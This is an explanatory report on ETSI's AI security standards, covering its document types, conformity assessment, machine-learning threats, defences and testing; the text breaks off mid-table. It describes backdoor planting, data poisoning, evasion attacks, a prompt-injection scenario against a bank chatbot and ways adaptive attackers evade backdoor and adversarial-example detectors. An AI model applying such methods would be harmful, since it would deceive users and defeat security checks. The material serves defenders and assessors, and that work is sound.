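# ETSI's Securing AI standards: from threat reports to baseline requirements that can be assessed

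## ETSI document types, "shall" and "should", and what conformity assessment means

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. It writes technical standards for information and communication technology, such as the GSM standard for mobile phones. Its members include network operators, manufacturers, government departments, universities and consultancies, and their representatives do most of the drafting. EU law recognises ETSI as one of three European standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC, according to ETSI's teaching slides *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023). ETSI publishes more than 2,500 standards a year, all free to download, according to its web page *Understanding standards*.

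ETSI has worked on the security of artificial intelligence since 2019, beginning with reports that describe attacks and defences. In 2025 it published baseline requirements, first as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223, which has 72 numbered provisions. Anyone who applies that standard, or judges whether a company has met it, needs to know which provisions an assessor can check, which call for a judgement that the standard gives no criterion for, and which are only advice. This depends partly on conventions that ETSI applies to all its documents.

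### From industry group to technical committee

The work started in ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing AI (ISG SAI), launched in October 2019. The trade publication Converge Digest reported that its founding members included BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei, Telefónica and the NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre. In its launch announcement, ETSI (2019) gave the group three aims: to secure AI components from attack, to defend against attackers who use AI to strengthen more conventional methods, and to use AI as part of the defence. EN 304 223 addresses the first aim, so a company that meets it has shown nothing about its defences against attackers who use AI elsewhere.

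An industry group has few formal requirements. Under the current rules, version 53 of ETSI's Directives (ETSI, 2026), four members can ask for a group and the Director-General can create it for up to two years at a time. Organisations outside ETSI can take part once they sign an agreement. But an industry group may not take on work that the European Commission has mandated.

ETSI replaced the group because of that restriction. On 17 October 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that its successor would be a full Technical Committee, TC SAI, which can contribute to standardisation requests, the Commission's formal requests to standards bodies for standards that support a law. The announcement mentioned the future AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the network security directive NIS2. The committee first met on 4 December 2023, elected Scott Cadzow as chair and adopted eleven work items, some inherited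 from the old group, as ETSI (2023) reported three days later.

The change did not at first bring the result ETSI had hoped for. Cadzow (2025) noted in a May slide presentation, *AI Security Standards*, that ETSI had not been invited to address the AI Act request, though he maintained that its output was still valid for the Act. The committee's current flyer (ETSI, 2026) keeps the three aims and adds the societal and safety impacts of AI.

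### Document types and who approves them

ETSI classifies its text as either normative, which sets out what to follow, or informative, which explains or surveys. Deleting the informative text would not change the technical substance. Four document types matter for the AI work, listed here from weakest to strongest.

A Group Report (GR) contains only informative text and needs approval only from the industry group that wrote it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), an early report from the AI group, has a disclaimer on its cover that it represents the views of the members who took part and not necessarily those of the whole membership.

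Like a Group Report, a Technical Report (TR) is purely informative and imposes no requirements. It has more standing because a technical committee approves it.

A Technical Specification (TS) is normative. The committee that drafted it approves it without a wider vote, and ETSI prefers this type when a document has to reach the market quickly. A TS can contain the same obligations as a European Standard, though only one committee has approved it.

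A European Standard (EN) needs approval from national standards organisations. In the ordinary procedure, described in ETSI's *Standards making process*, each organisation consults in its own country on the committee's draft and casts a weighted vote. The draft passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes. If technical comments lead the committee to make even minor changes, there is another vote. After publication, the national organisations must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. By default, they have three months to announce the new standard and six more to publish it.

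ETSI requires committees working on young technologies to keep to Technical Specifications until the provisions are "stable", even where a European Standard would otherwise be the right choice. The AI baseline went from a Technical Specification to a European Standard within 2025, which is quick for such an unsettled field. This speed is not evidence that assessors had already tried out the provisions.

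A European Standard (EN) remains voluntary, but it gains a legal role when it becomes a harmonised standard. This happens when ETSI has written it at the Commission's request to support EU legislation and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard then gives a presumption of conformity with the law it covers. The "EN" label alone does not show that a standard is harmonised. The rest of this report rarely refers to ETSI's other document types (the Group Specification, the ETSI Standard, the ETSI Guide and the Special Report).

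Reports, specifications and European Standards from committees share one number series. A document keeps its serial number when it moves up a type, so the numbers of TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 differ only in the first digit. Industry groups number their documents separately. When a committee takes over one of these documents, it opens a new work item, treats the full old text as a stable draft, revises it and publishes the result under a new number. The old version can stay online unchanged, so anyone who searches for the problem statement may find both GR SAI 004, from December 2020, and TR 104 221, from January 2025.

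| Subject | Industry group's number | Committee's number | Current type | Date of current type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 | TS 104 050 | Technical Specification | 2025 |
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 | TR 104 221 | Technical Report | January 2025 |
| Mitigation strategy | GR SAI 005 | TR 104 222 | Technical Report | July 2024 |
| Data supply chain security | GR SAI 002 | TR 104 048 | Technical Report | January 2025 |
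| Security testing of AI | – | TR 104 066 | Technical Report | July 2024 |
| Baseline requirements, first form | – | TS 104 223 | Technical Specification | 2025 |
| Implementation guide | – | TR 104 128 | Technical Report | 2025 |
| Baseline requirements, current form | – | EN 304 223 | European Standard | December 2025 |

Most of the committee's document numbers and dates come from Cadzow. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the ontology under its old number. The date of the European Standard comes from arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a page on a software quality site.

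### What the verbs mean

The Drafting Rules in ETSI's Directives fix the meanings of a small set of verbs used in ETSI documents. For example, "The developer shall keep a log of changes to the model" is a requirement, which ETSI defines as something "from which no deviation is permitted", so a developer without a log does not conform. "The developer should keep a log" is a recommendation. It marks one course as particularly suitable, but a developer who ignores it can still claim conformity. "The developer may keep a log" gives permission, and "A log can reveal tampering" only states a possibility.

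ETSI bars "must" except in direct quotations. It uses "will" for the expected behaviour of things outside the document's scope, such as a network that answers a terminal. A plain present tense ("the developer keeps a log") counts as a statement of fact, even if it sounds like an order.

ETSI allows a standard to contain both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"), and EN 304 223 contains both. Treating all 72 of its provisions as obligations therefore overstates what it requires. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, argued, however, that a standard ought to state unambiguously what users must do to claim compliance, and that "should" therefore belongs in guidance documents and technical reports.

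The verb in a requirement determines how binding it is, but not whether anyone can check it. Two invented examples, "the developer shall publish a cryptographic hash of each released model" and "the developer shall protect each released model appropriately", are equally binding. An assessor can check the first in minutes by computing the hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and comparing it with the published one. To check the second, the assessor has to decide what "appropriately" means, and another assessor may decide differently.

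ETSI's own rules for writing documents can be used to judge its requirements. A document that sets requirements is to include limiting values for any quantifiable characteristic, and where suppliers have to state their own values, it is to specify how to measure and state them. ETSI also wants its documents to be understandable to qualified people who did not help draft them. A requirement for a quantity that gives no limit and no method of measurement does not meet these rules. The rules are less useful for duties that can't be expressed as numbers, which make up much of security management.

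The reports contain no requirements that anyone could conform to. Each ETSI document has a standard note near the front on the verbs it uses. In ETSI's problem statement, that note covers "should", "may", "need not", "will" and "can", with their negatives, but not "shall". The note in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft Technical Report from the new committee, also leaves out "shall". By contrast, ETSI's *Modal verbs terminology*, the corresponding note in a document from outside the AI work, begins with "shall" and "shall not".

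ETSI allows requirements only in normative documents, and its guidance for drafters is to avoid "shall", "must", "has to" and any other wording that implies a requirement when writing reports. A supplier who advertises compliance with the mitigation report, TR 104 222, may well have made good use of it, but the report contains no requirements to comply with. Nor does the implementation guide, TR 104 128, which gives example measures for each provision of the baseline. An assessor can consult those examples to see what the drafters intended, but cannot fail a company for choosing a different measure.

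### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment means showing, by inspection, test or audit, that something fulfils specified requirements. ETSI's titles also use "conformance assessment". The three usual forms differ in who does the checking. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to banks. In first-party assessment, or self-declaration, the company examines the chatbot itself and signs a declaration that it meets the standard. In second-party assessment, a bank sends its own security staff to examine the chatbot before buying it. In third-party assessment, the company hires a body that has no interest in the chatbot as seller or user to examine it.

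Independence removes one reason to distrust a result, but it does not make the examination thorough. A supplier with full access to its training data and source code may find more than an outside auditor who has three days and a folder of documents, so how far a result can be trusted also depends a good deal on what evidence the assessor saw.

In certification, an independent body attests that a product, process or management system fulfils the requirements. In accreditation, a higher authority, usually a national one such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. A chatbot can therefore be certified but not accredited. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, but buyers then have to judge their competence for themselves.

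Assessing conformity takes more than a list of requirements. The summary in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 17007:2026* (2026) shows that the international guidance on drafting documents for assessment distinguishes three kinds of content: requirements for the object being assessed, methods for a particular assessment activity (such as a test method), and rules for the whole scheme, including provisions for the organisations that do the assessing. A set of "shall" sentences supplies only the requirements. Without agreed methods, two competent assessors can examine the same chatbot against the same requirement and reach opposite results without either making a mistake.

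### Five attacks on machine learning

The attacks that the requirements are meant to prevent determine what an assessor looks for. Most of ETSI's AI work concerns machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behaviour from training data. Five kinds of attack on such models come up repeatedly.

Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A spammer might open thousands of e-mail accounts and mark junk messages as legitimate, so that a filter trained on those reports starts to let junk through.

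A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a particular input. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant one. For example, an attacker could target the face recognition system at an office door by adding training pictures of various people in one distinctive pair of glasses, all labelled as the managing director. The system would work normally until someone wore the glasses, and would then identify that person as the managing director. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the test data would have to include the trigger.

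An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't need access to the training process, only to something the model will receive as input.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. A competitor could submit a hundred thousand invented applicants to a paid credit-scoring service and train its own model on the scores.

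Membership inference attempts to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. An insurer who holds one person's details might notice that the model's predictions for that person have unusually high confidence, and conclude that they were one of those patients. The model's answers can all be correct during both membership inference and extraction, so an accuracy test will not detect either attack.

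## Listing the threats: the problem statement and the threat definitions

A company can't show that it has protected an AI system until it has listed the threats to that system. EN 304 223 has a provision on threat modelling, and ETSI's problem statement, published as GR SAI 004 in 2020 and reissued as TR 104 221 in 2025, is a good place to start the list.

ETSI treats AI security as protecting three properties throughout a system's life. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access information. Integrity means information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means authorised users can use the system when they need it.

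### Eight stages, eleven entries

ETSI divides the life of a machine learning system into eight stages. For each stage, it notes which of the three properties faces a problem that ordinary software does not have. It lists a problem for eleven of the 24 combinations of stage and property.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for a bank's customers. It downloads a language model that another firm published, trains it further on old support conversations, connects it to the bank's help pages and updates it every few months using customer feedback. The table pairs ETSI's entries with invented threats to this chatbot.

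| Stage | ETSI's entry | A threat to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | A fraudster floods the support line with conversations meant for the training set |
| Data curation | Integrity | A labelling contractor marks bad answers as good ones |
| Model design | Generic issues only | – |
| Software build | Generic issues only | – |
| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Someone with access to the training code plants a backdoor |
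| Testing | Availability | The test set lacks the unusual questions that make the chatbot fail |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | A user's queries reveal whether one customer's conversation was in the training data |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability | Malicious feedback ends up in the next version |

ETSI deliberately leaves out problems common to all hardware and software. For example, the data acquisition row omits confidentiality because theft from storage is an ordinary security problem. The company therefore also needs a conventional threat list to cover risks such as a stolen administrator password, which could expose every support conversation.

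ETSI considers training the most critical stage because it establishes how the system behaves. Some of the attacks it describes at this stage are hard to notice afterwards. An attacker who knows nothing about the model's parameters can add artificial examples to the training data, designed so that the trained model's responses to them reveal information about the original data. An attacker who knows some of the parameters can hide information in their unused bits. An attacker who can modify the learning algorithm can make the model wrong on chosen inputs but correct on the customer's test set, so a bank that relies on its own acceptance test would not detect the attack.

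Some attacks fall under more than one of the three properties. ETSI lists poisoning under integrity at data acquisition and under availability at training, and it lists evasion under both at deployment. It is simpler to use the properties to look for attacks, then list each attack once with all its consequences. ETSI also lists no integrity threat for testing, although an attacker who can alter the test set could hide a fault.

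### Systems built on someone else's model

ETSI's view that design and build raise no problems specific to machine learning fits a company that collects its own data and trains its own model. The chatbot company instead chose a base model from another firm, which had acquired and curated the data and run the main training. That choice is a design decision, and it exposes the chatbot to the threats from all those stages.

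ETSI notes in the problem statement that a "student" model can inherit backdoors from its "teacher". ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025) says that further training on local data does not necessarily remove the effects of poisoning from a pre-trained model. It concludes that the model supply chain needs assurance alongside the data and software supply chains. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, includes design and implementation among the phases that attacks can reach. It also warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models.

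ETSI's classification has some merit. Software developers have long dealt with tampered components, and ETSI notes that standard supply chain practices can handle malicious changes to training code. But those practices mostly establish where a component came from and that nobody altered it on the way. A matching hash shows that the company has the file the supplier released, but the supplier may have trained the model on tampered data. Reviewers can also learn much less from inspecting the numbers in a trained model than from reading suspicious source code.

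So "generic issues only" no longer holds for systems like the chatbot. Their threat lists need an entry under model design that names the base model and its supplier, and states what the supplier has disclosed about the training data.

### What attackers know and when they act

ETSI sorts attacks into three types by how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker knows the system's inputs and outputs in all three. In a full knowledge attack, the attacker also knows its internal design and operations. In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker has limited knowledge of these, and in a zero knowledge attack, none. Vassilev and colleagues use the more common names white-box, gray-box and black-box. Their white-box attacker may also know which defences the system has.

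Attackers with zero knowledge can still do a lot of damage. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than a thousand queries. Attacks also often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack with full knowledge of it, and then use that attack on the real target. Secrecy about the design is therefore weak protection. The chatbot company has little secrecy anyway, because anyone can download its base model, and an attacker who identifies that model has at least partial knowledge.

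ETSI's types do not cover what an attacker can access. A disgruntled labelling contractor may know nothing about the model and still be able to poison it. Vassilev and colleagues list such capabilities separately from knowledge. These include control over the training data, model, source code or inputs, and the ability to submit queries. A useful threat list has separate columns for knowledge and capabilities.

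According to ETSI, a poisoning attack requires the attacker to act only during training, while a backdoor attack also requires them to supply the trigger after release. The company can therefore stop a backdoor attack either by finding the backdoor before release or by blocking the trigger in use. Watching users' inputs will not expose ordinary poisoning, because the attacker doesn't need to do anything after release.

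ETSI does not always keep to this distinction. It counts replacing an entire deployed model as poisoning, though that happens after training. It also describes backdoors triggered by a model update. Recording when each of the attacker's actions happens avoids arguments over which name applies.

### Theoretical and practical attacks

In 2020 ETSI judged that theoretical attacks on AI had become plentiful but that practical attacks "with sufficient motivation and impact" were less common. It thought many attacks were only of academic interest because attackers lacked a motive or a reward.

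Its chapter on real-world cases supports this. Four of the six topics concern imitating people, through deepfakes, handwriting, voices and conversation. The other two, ad blockers and malware detection, are based on researchers' demonstrations. None of the six involves poisoning or a backdoor. ETSI's closest example to a real poisoning incident appears in a passage on bias, which describes a chatbot launched in 2016 that internet trolls manipulated into posting highly offensive messages within hours.

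The 2025 text reverses the general judgement. ETSI now writes that practical attacks with real impact are increasingly being observed, although the old sentence about academic interest remains eleven pages later. It also cites ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which forecasts further growth. But the attacks ETSI singles out use generative AI or impersonate people with deepfakes. These are mostly attacks made with AI, which EN 304 223 does not address, and they provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks an AI model.

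Vassilev and colleagues offer better evidence of attacks against models. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else, to claim unemployment benefits. In 2022, according to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

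ETSI's 2020 judgement therefore underrated evasion, at least where money was at stake. A tester who tries only sophisticated attacks may also miss the ones criminals use. These cases are too old to establish how likely an attack on a chatbot is in 2026, so a company rating its threats needs more recent incidents. It could look for them in ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

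### What ETSI changed in 2025, and prompt injection

Apart from that reversal, ETSI made only light revisions to the problem statement. It added "Results" to the list of stages, between deployment and updates, but did not explain it or add it to the table, so the list now has nine stages and the table eight. It added references to the AI Act, including the Act's requirement to test high-risk systems. It also warned that the spread of specialised AI hardware may lead people to use AI in domains where it is unsuitable, and it described cases like the 2016 chatbot as societal security problems that are hard to isolate as cybersecurity issues. The chapter on attack types is almost word for word the same and keeps its four headings of poisoning, input attacks, backdoors and reverse engineering.

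Prompt injection appears in neither version. In this attack, someone puts instructions into the text that a language model receives so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker may be the user, or may put the instructions in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page, which is called indirect prompt injection. If outsiders can post comments on the bank's help pages, one could write a comment that makes the chatbot give customers a fraudster's telephone number. Vassilev and colleagues list both forms as threats to availability, integrity and privacy.

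ETSI defines an input attack as one in which an attacker modifies the input to make the system malfunction. This is broad enough to include prompt injection, but ETSI's examples are altered pixels and a doctored traffic sign. A company could work carefully through the whole text without thinking of prompt injection through a comment on a help page. For the chatbot, this is probably the most serious omission. The company itself has to add the threat at the deployment stage, under all three properties.

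### The threat ontology

TS 104 050 does not mention prompt injection either, but it helps readers describe threats precisely. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, an entry in the AI Standards Hub's online catalogue of standards, the work behind it started from the premise that there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI.

In information science, an ontology is a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them. A taxonomy records only that one thing is a kind of another, as forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. ETSI adds relations with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "threat agent enacts threat". This makes it possible to record combined attacks, such as one in which an attacker has to intercept data before posing as an authorised user.

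ETSI defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and a harmful action by the agent against the asset. A complete entry in the chatbot's threat list therefore includes all three, as in "A labelling contractor mislabels the support conversations". The company can also see from this entry whose access to review. "Data poisoning" alone is incomplete because it leaves out the agent.

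ETSI groups attacks by whether the attacker wants a model to do the wrong thing (evasion), learn the wrong thing (poisoning and backdoors) or reveal the wrong thing (extraction and membership inference). An attacker may pursue one aim to help with another, for example by stealing a model to prepare an evasion attack on it. ETSI also names five classes of people around a deployed system: data owners, providers of the system or model, providers of training data, consumers, and outsiders who can influence its inputs. One person can belong to several classes. The bank's customers are consumers of the chatbot and also provide training data through their feedback.

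TS 104 050 is less useful for deciding which threats matter most. ETSI gives an illustrative formula, Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + µ, in which Y is the domain the ontology explains, each X is a concept, each β represents that concept's relationship to the domain, and µ covers unknown concepts. ETSI gives no values for β, so the formula can't be used to calculate anything.

The earlier version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), Group Report GR SAI 001, included a chapter on risk assessment. It defined risk as impact, scored from 1 to 3, multiplied by likelihood, a weighted sum of factors for system knowledge, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment. ETSI dropped the chapter from the specification, so a company that wants the method has to consult its source, the general security specification TS 102 165-1.

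TS 104 050 is a Technical Specification, so it can contain requirements, and it has two. The first is that AI "shall be considered" in connection with the key terms of a sentence about how threat agents exploit vulnerabilities. The second is that an AI agent in adversarial mode "shall be modelled" as a specialised kind of threat agent. ETSI's 2022 report used "should be considered" and "is modelled" instead. The specification's parallel sentence about AI in defence still reads "is modelled", which under ETSI's conventions is a statement of fact, not a requirement.

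An assessor can check the modelling requirement by looking at a company's threat diagrams. The requirement to consider AI has no criterion for how much consideration is enough. Both requirements cover only how a company describes threats, so a company could meet them and still leave its chatbot undefended. The specification is mainly useful because other documents can refer to its definitions.

### Tests without an agreed method

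An assessor with a finished threat list knows what to test for but still needs a way to test for it. ETSI discusses two methods, one of which is adversarial testing, a search for inputs that make a model fail. Finding such an input proves that the model has a weakness, but finding none doesn't rule one out, because a better search might still succeed.

Formal verification aims to prove that the system meets its specification. Checking every possible input is usually impractical, because even ten grey pixels with 256 shades each allow about 10²⁴ combinations. More efficient methods calculate geometric bounds that contain every output the model could give for a set of inputs. If everything within those bounds is acceptable, no input in the set can cause a failure.

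ETSI concluded in 2020 that standardising the algorithms for adversarial testing and formal verification "will be important" for ensuring robust models. It kept that sentence in 2025, in the chapter where it added a reference to the AI Act's testing requirement. Another ETSI committee has since published a document on testing practices for machine learning systems, according to *certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus.

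The choice of attack algorithm can decide the result of a test. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that got past 13 defences by designing attacks to fit them. An assessor who reports that no attack on the chatbot succeeded therefore has to state which attacks they tried, how many queries they used and how they changed the input, because other choices might have succeeded.

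## Choosing and testing defences: the mitigation and security testing reports

Once a company has listed the threats to its AI system, it has to choose defences and test whether they work. ETSI has a survey for each task. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), Group Report GR SAI 005, covers defences, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), Technical Report TR 104 066, covers tests.

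ETSI's current survey of defences is TR 104 222, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). It has the same grid of defences and 96 references as the 2021 edition, with none of the references dated after 2021, so it is best read as a survey of research up to about 2020. Like the problem statement, it has no entry for prompt injection.

### The grid of defences

ETSI first sorts attacks by when they happen. Training attacks (poisoning and backdoors) happen during development. Inference attacks happen during inference, when the deployed model runs on new inputs. ETSI lists three inference attacks, which are evasion, model stealing (its name for model extraction) and data extraction. Data extraction covers membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker works back from a model's output to an input that would produce it.

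ETSI then divides the defences into two types. "Model enhancement" defences change the model, for example its parameters or the way it learns. "Model-agnostic" defences work on the model's inputs, its outputs or the system around it, without changing the model.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that work around it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data quality, data sanitisation, blocking poisoning during training | Output restoration |
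| Backdoor | Better data quality, data sanitisation, trigger detection in training data, model restoration | Trigger detection in inputs, trigger deactivation, backdoor detection |
| Evasion | Data preprocessing, model hardening, robustness evaluation | Detection of adversarial examples, input restoration, output restoration |
| Model stealing | Intellectual property management, such as watermarks | Query limits, detection of stealing, output obfuscation, fingerprinting |
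| Data extraction | Building privacy into the data, training with privacy | Query limits, obfuscated confidence scores |

The bank chatbot company trains its downloaded model further, so it can use defences from both columns. A company that only rents access to a model over the internet is mostly limited to those in the right-hand column. ETSI reverses this in one sentence, which remains in the 2024 edition. It writes that if nobody can update a deployed model, only model enhancement defences are possible. By ETSI's own definitions, it must mean model-agnostic defences.

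ETSI also notes that researchers are still working out how defences against different attacks interfere with each other, so a company can't assume that combining one defence from each row will protect its system.

### Defences against poisoning

According to ETSI, poisoning is easy to detect in testing if the inputs stay similar over time, the developer rarely updates the model and the test set is large and representative. Measuring accuracy for each class separately helps, since an attack may affect only one. The threat is greater for systems such as spam filters and malware scanners, which need frequent retraining on data that attackers can supply.

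Real incidents fit this description. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of e-mails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and that someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal to make it misclassify the whole family. Both models kept learning after release. The chatbot company retrains on customer feedback, so it too has to check each new batch of data.

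*Changing the model.* Data sanitisation removes harmful records before the final training. The earliest method in ETSI's survey is Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). For each record, the developer trains the model with and without it, and discards the record if the model performs worse with it.

This takes a lot of computation. If a spam filter has 10,000 training messages and takes one minute to train, checking every message would take about a week. A later method groups records by provenance (where they came from) and checks each group once. If the messages came from 200 senders, this would take less than four hours. ETSI reports that this method also gives better results than RONI, because records from the same source tend to be either all poisoned or all clean. However, it depends on correct information about the source.

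ETSI writes that RONI performs worse than later methods. One likely reason is that a single message among 10,000 may have too little effect to measure, even if a hundred such messages together do harm. Another method, TRIM, gives much better results, but only for linear regression, not for neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs, "notoriously challenging to defend against".

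One defence that works around the model is bagging, in which the developer trains several models on different samples of the data and takes the majority vote of their outputs. If poisoned messages corrupt two of five spam filters, the other three still outvote them. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one. ETSI's main reservation is that bagging needs enough trustworthy data, which the most threatened applications lack.

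Some newer voting methods give a guarantee that an assessor can calculate. Vassilev and colleagues mention one, Deep Partition Aggregation, which is not among ETSI's references. The developer splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a poisoned record can affect only one vote. Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 that a message is spam. An attacker would have to switch 30 votes to reverse the result, so 29 added records cannot do it. The drawback is that each model learns from only about one per cent of the data.

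A company can also protect the data before it arrives. ETSI covers this in a separate report on the data supply chain, TR 104 048, but warns that where attackers are active, this protection takes substantial effort and may be infeasible.

### Defences against backdoors

Most of the backdoor defences in ETSI's survey look for statistical traces that a trigger leaves. Neural Cleanse examines the model before use. For each employee in the earlier face recognition example, the tester would calculate the smallest change that makes the system identify anyone's picture as that employee. If the change for the managing director is far smaller than for everyone else, the system probably has a backdoor for the managing director, and the developer can retrain the model to remove it. ETSI notes that the method's assumption about trigger size fails when triggers vary in size.

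STRIP checks inputs while the system is running. It makes several altered copies of each new picture and compares the system's answers. The answers for an ordinary face vary as the picture changes, but a face with the trigger glasses is still identified as the managing director. ETSI cautions that not all triggers behave this way. STRIP works without access to the model's parameters, but it requires several extra queries for every picture.

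### Defences against evasion

*Changing the model.* In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on each training example to find a small change that makes the current model wrong, then trains the model on the altered example with the correct label. The developer repeats the attack throughout training because an improved model needs new altered examples.

If the attack takes ten steps for each example, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, adversarial training takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training. ETSI singles out adversarial training as comparatively effective, even against attackers who adapt, but says it doesn't provide enough robustness for some applications. ETSI also writes that hardening techniques like this one preserve the model's accuracy, but Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered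 inputs. They describe a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in all the evasion defences that have held up. A company should therefore measure accuracy on unaltered inputs before and after adversarial training.

One defence that leaves the model unchanged uses random noise to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Such an input often lies only just past the boundary between two classes, so noise can push it back. The system runs the model on noisy copies of an incoming picture and analyses the answers. If the model classifies the picture as a speed limit sign but many of the noisy copies as stop signs, the system treats the picture as suspicious.

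The model doesn't change, but it has to run several times for each input, and the developer has to build the detector from the original training data. ETSI reports good results on three image collections against three known attacks. These results don't show what would happen if an attacker looked for an image that fools both the model and the detector.

### Defences against stealing and data extraction

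A watermark can help a developer prove ownership of a stolen model, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The developer trains the model to give a prearranged answer to certain unusual inputs, and then tries those inputs on the suspected copy. ETSI points out that this uses a backdoor as a defence. Watermarking might also interfere with other defences, because a backdoor detector could flag the developer's own watermark.

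Other methods look for theft in progress. PRADA checks whether the distribution of a user's queries differs from normal use. It detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives, but an attacker can evade it by imitating normal queries.

A developer can defend against membership inference with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. This gives a provable guarantee, but ETSI reports a significant loss of accuracy for large models on complex data. Adding noise to the confidence scores that users see is less drastic, since it leaves the trained model unchanged.

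### How the defences fare against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker designs the attack to defeat the specific defence in use. ETSI acknowledges that researchers have proposed and broken evasion defences "at high speed", and its survey includes some that had already been broken. One of these is gradient masking, which is meant to hide the information an attacker uses to work out which changes to an input will fool the model.

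*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the evidence on defences against adversarial examples. Researchers got past all ten of the detection methods they tested. In another study, they found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference relied on a form of gradient masking, and they defeated all seven. These results raise serious doubts about the right-hand column of ETSI's grid, where detection is a main option for a company that can't change its model.

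Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of evasion defence that have held up: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result. But according to the 2026 review, that size is typically so small that even changes people cannot see can exceed it. The review also finds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other types of attack, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory in every respect.

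The backdoor detectors have a similar problem. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse identified conventionally backdoored models but could not distinguish clean models from backdoored models adapted to escape detection.

ETSI argues that a defence can still be good enough for some uses after researchers have broken it, because adaptive attacks take more effort and are therefore less likely. The phishing attackers who only cropped and blurred their images partly support this argument. The argument is weaker when a successful attack would be worth a lot of money. A company that relies on it should record in its threat list that it expects only unsophisticated attackers, so that an assessor can question the assumption.

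The same problem affects tests of prompt injection defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's AI model, treats tests with fixed attacks as useful only for setting a baseline, because an attacker who knows the defence will probably optimise attacks against it.

### What the testing report covers

TR 104 066 describes how to test a machine learning component by itself. Testing how the component works with the rest of a system is out of scope. The bank could use the report to test how its chatbot's model responds to altered questions, but not whether a malicious comment on a help page can reach the model and make it mislead a customer.

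ETSI says in the introduction to its security testing report that testing should extend to training data. But all the techniques it then describes feed inputs to a trained model, and most test for evasion. A company needs other tests for poisoning, backdoors and leaks of training data.

Three of the techniques come from ordinary software testing. In fuzzing, the tester makes many random changes to existing inputs and keeps the changed inputs that produce new behaviour inside the model. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems and looks for differences between their outputs. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, such as rewording a question whose answer should stay the same.

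The rest are adversarial attacks, which ETSI uses as test methods. It compares 20 of them. Twelve need full knowledge of the model and eight need only its inputs and outputs. The simplest is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which uses the formula

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, J measures the model's error, and ε is the size of the change. For each pixel of a picture, the tester calculates whether lightening or darkening it would increase the error, then changes it by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps while keeping the total change within a limit.

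A tester without access to the model's internals can estimate the same information from many queries, train a substitute model or search at random. The table gives ETSI's ratings for five of the techniques. "Quality" mainly means how close the altered input stays to the original.

| Technique | Knowledge of the model | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality |
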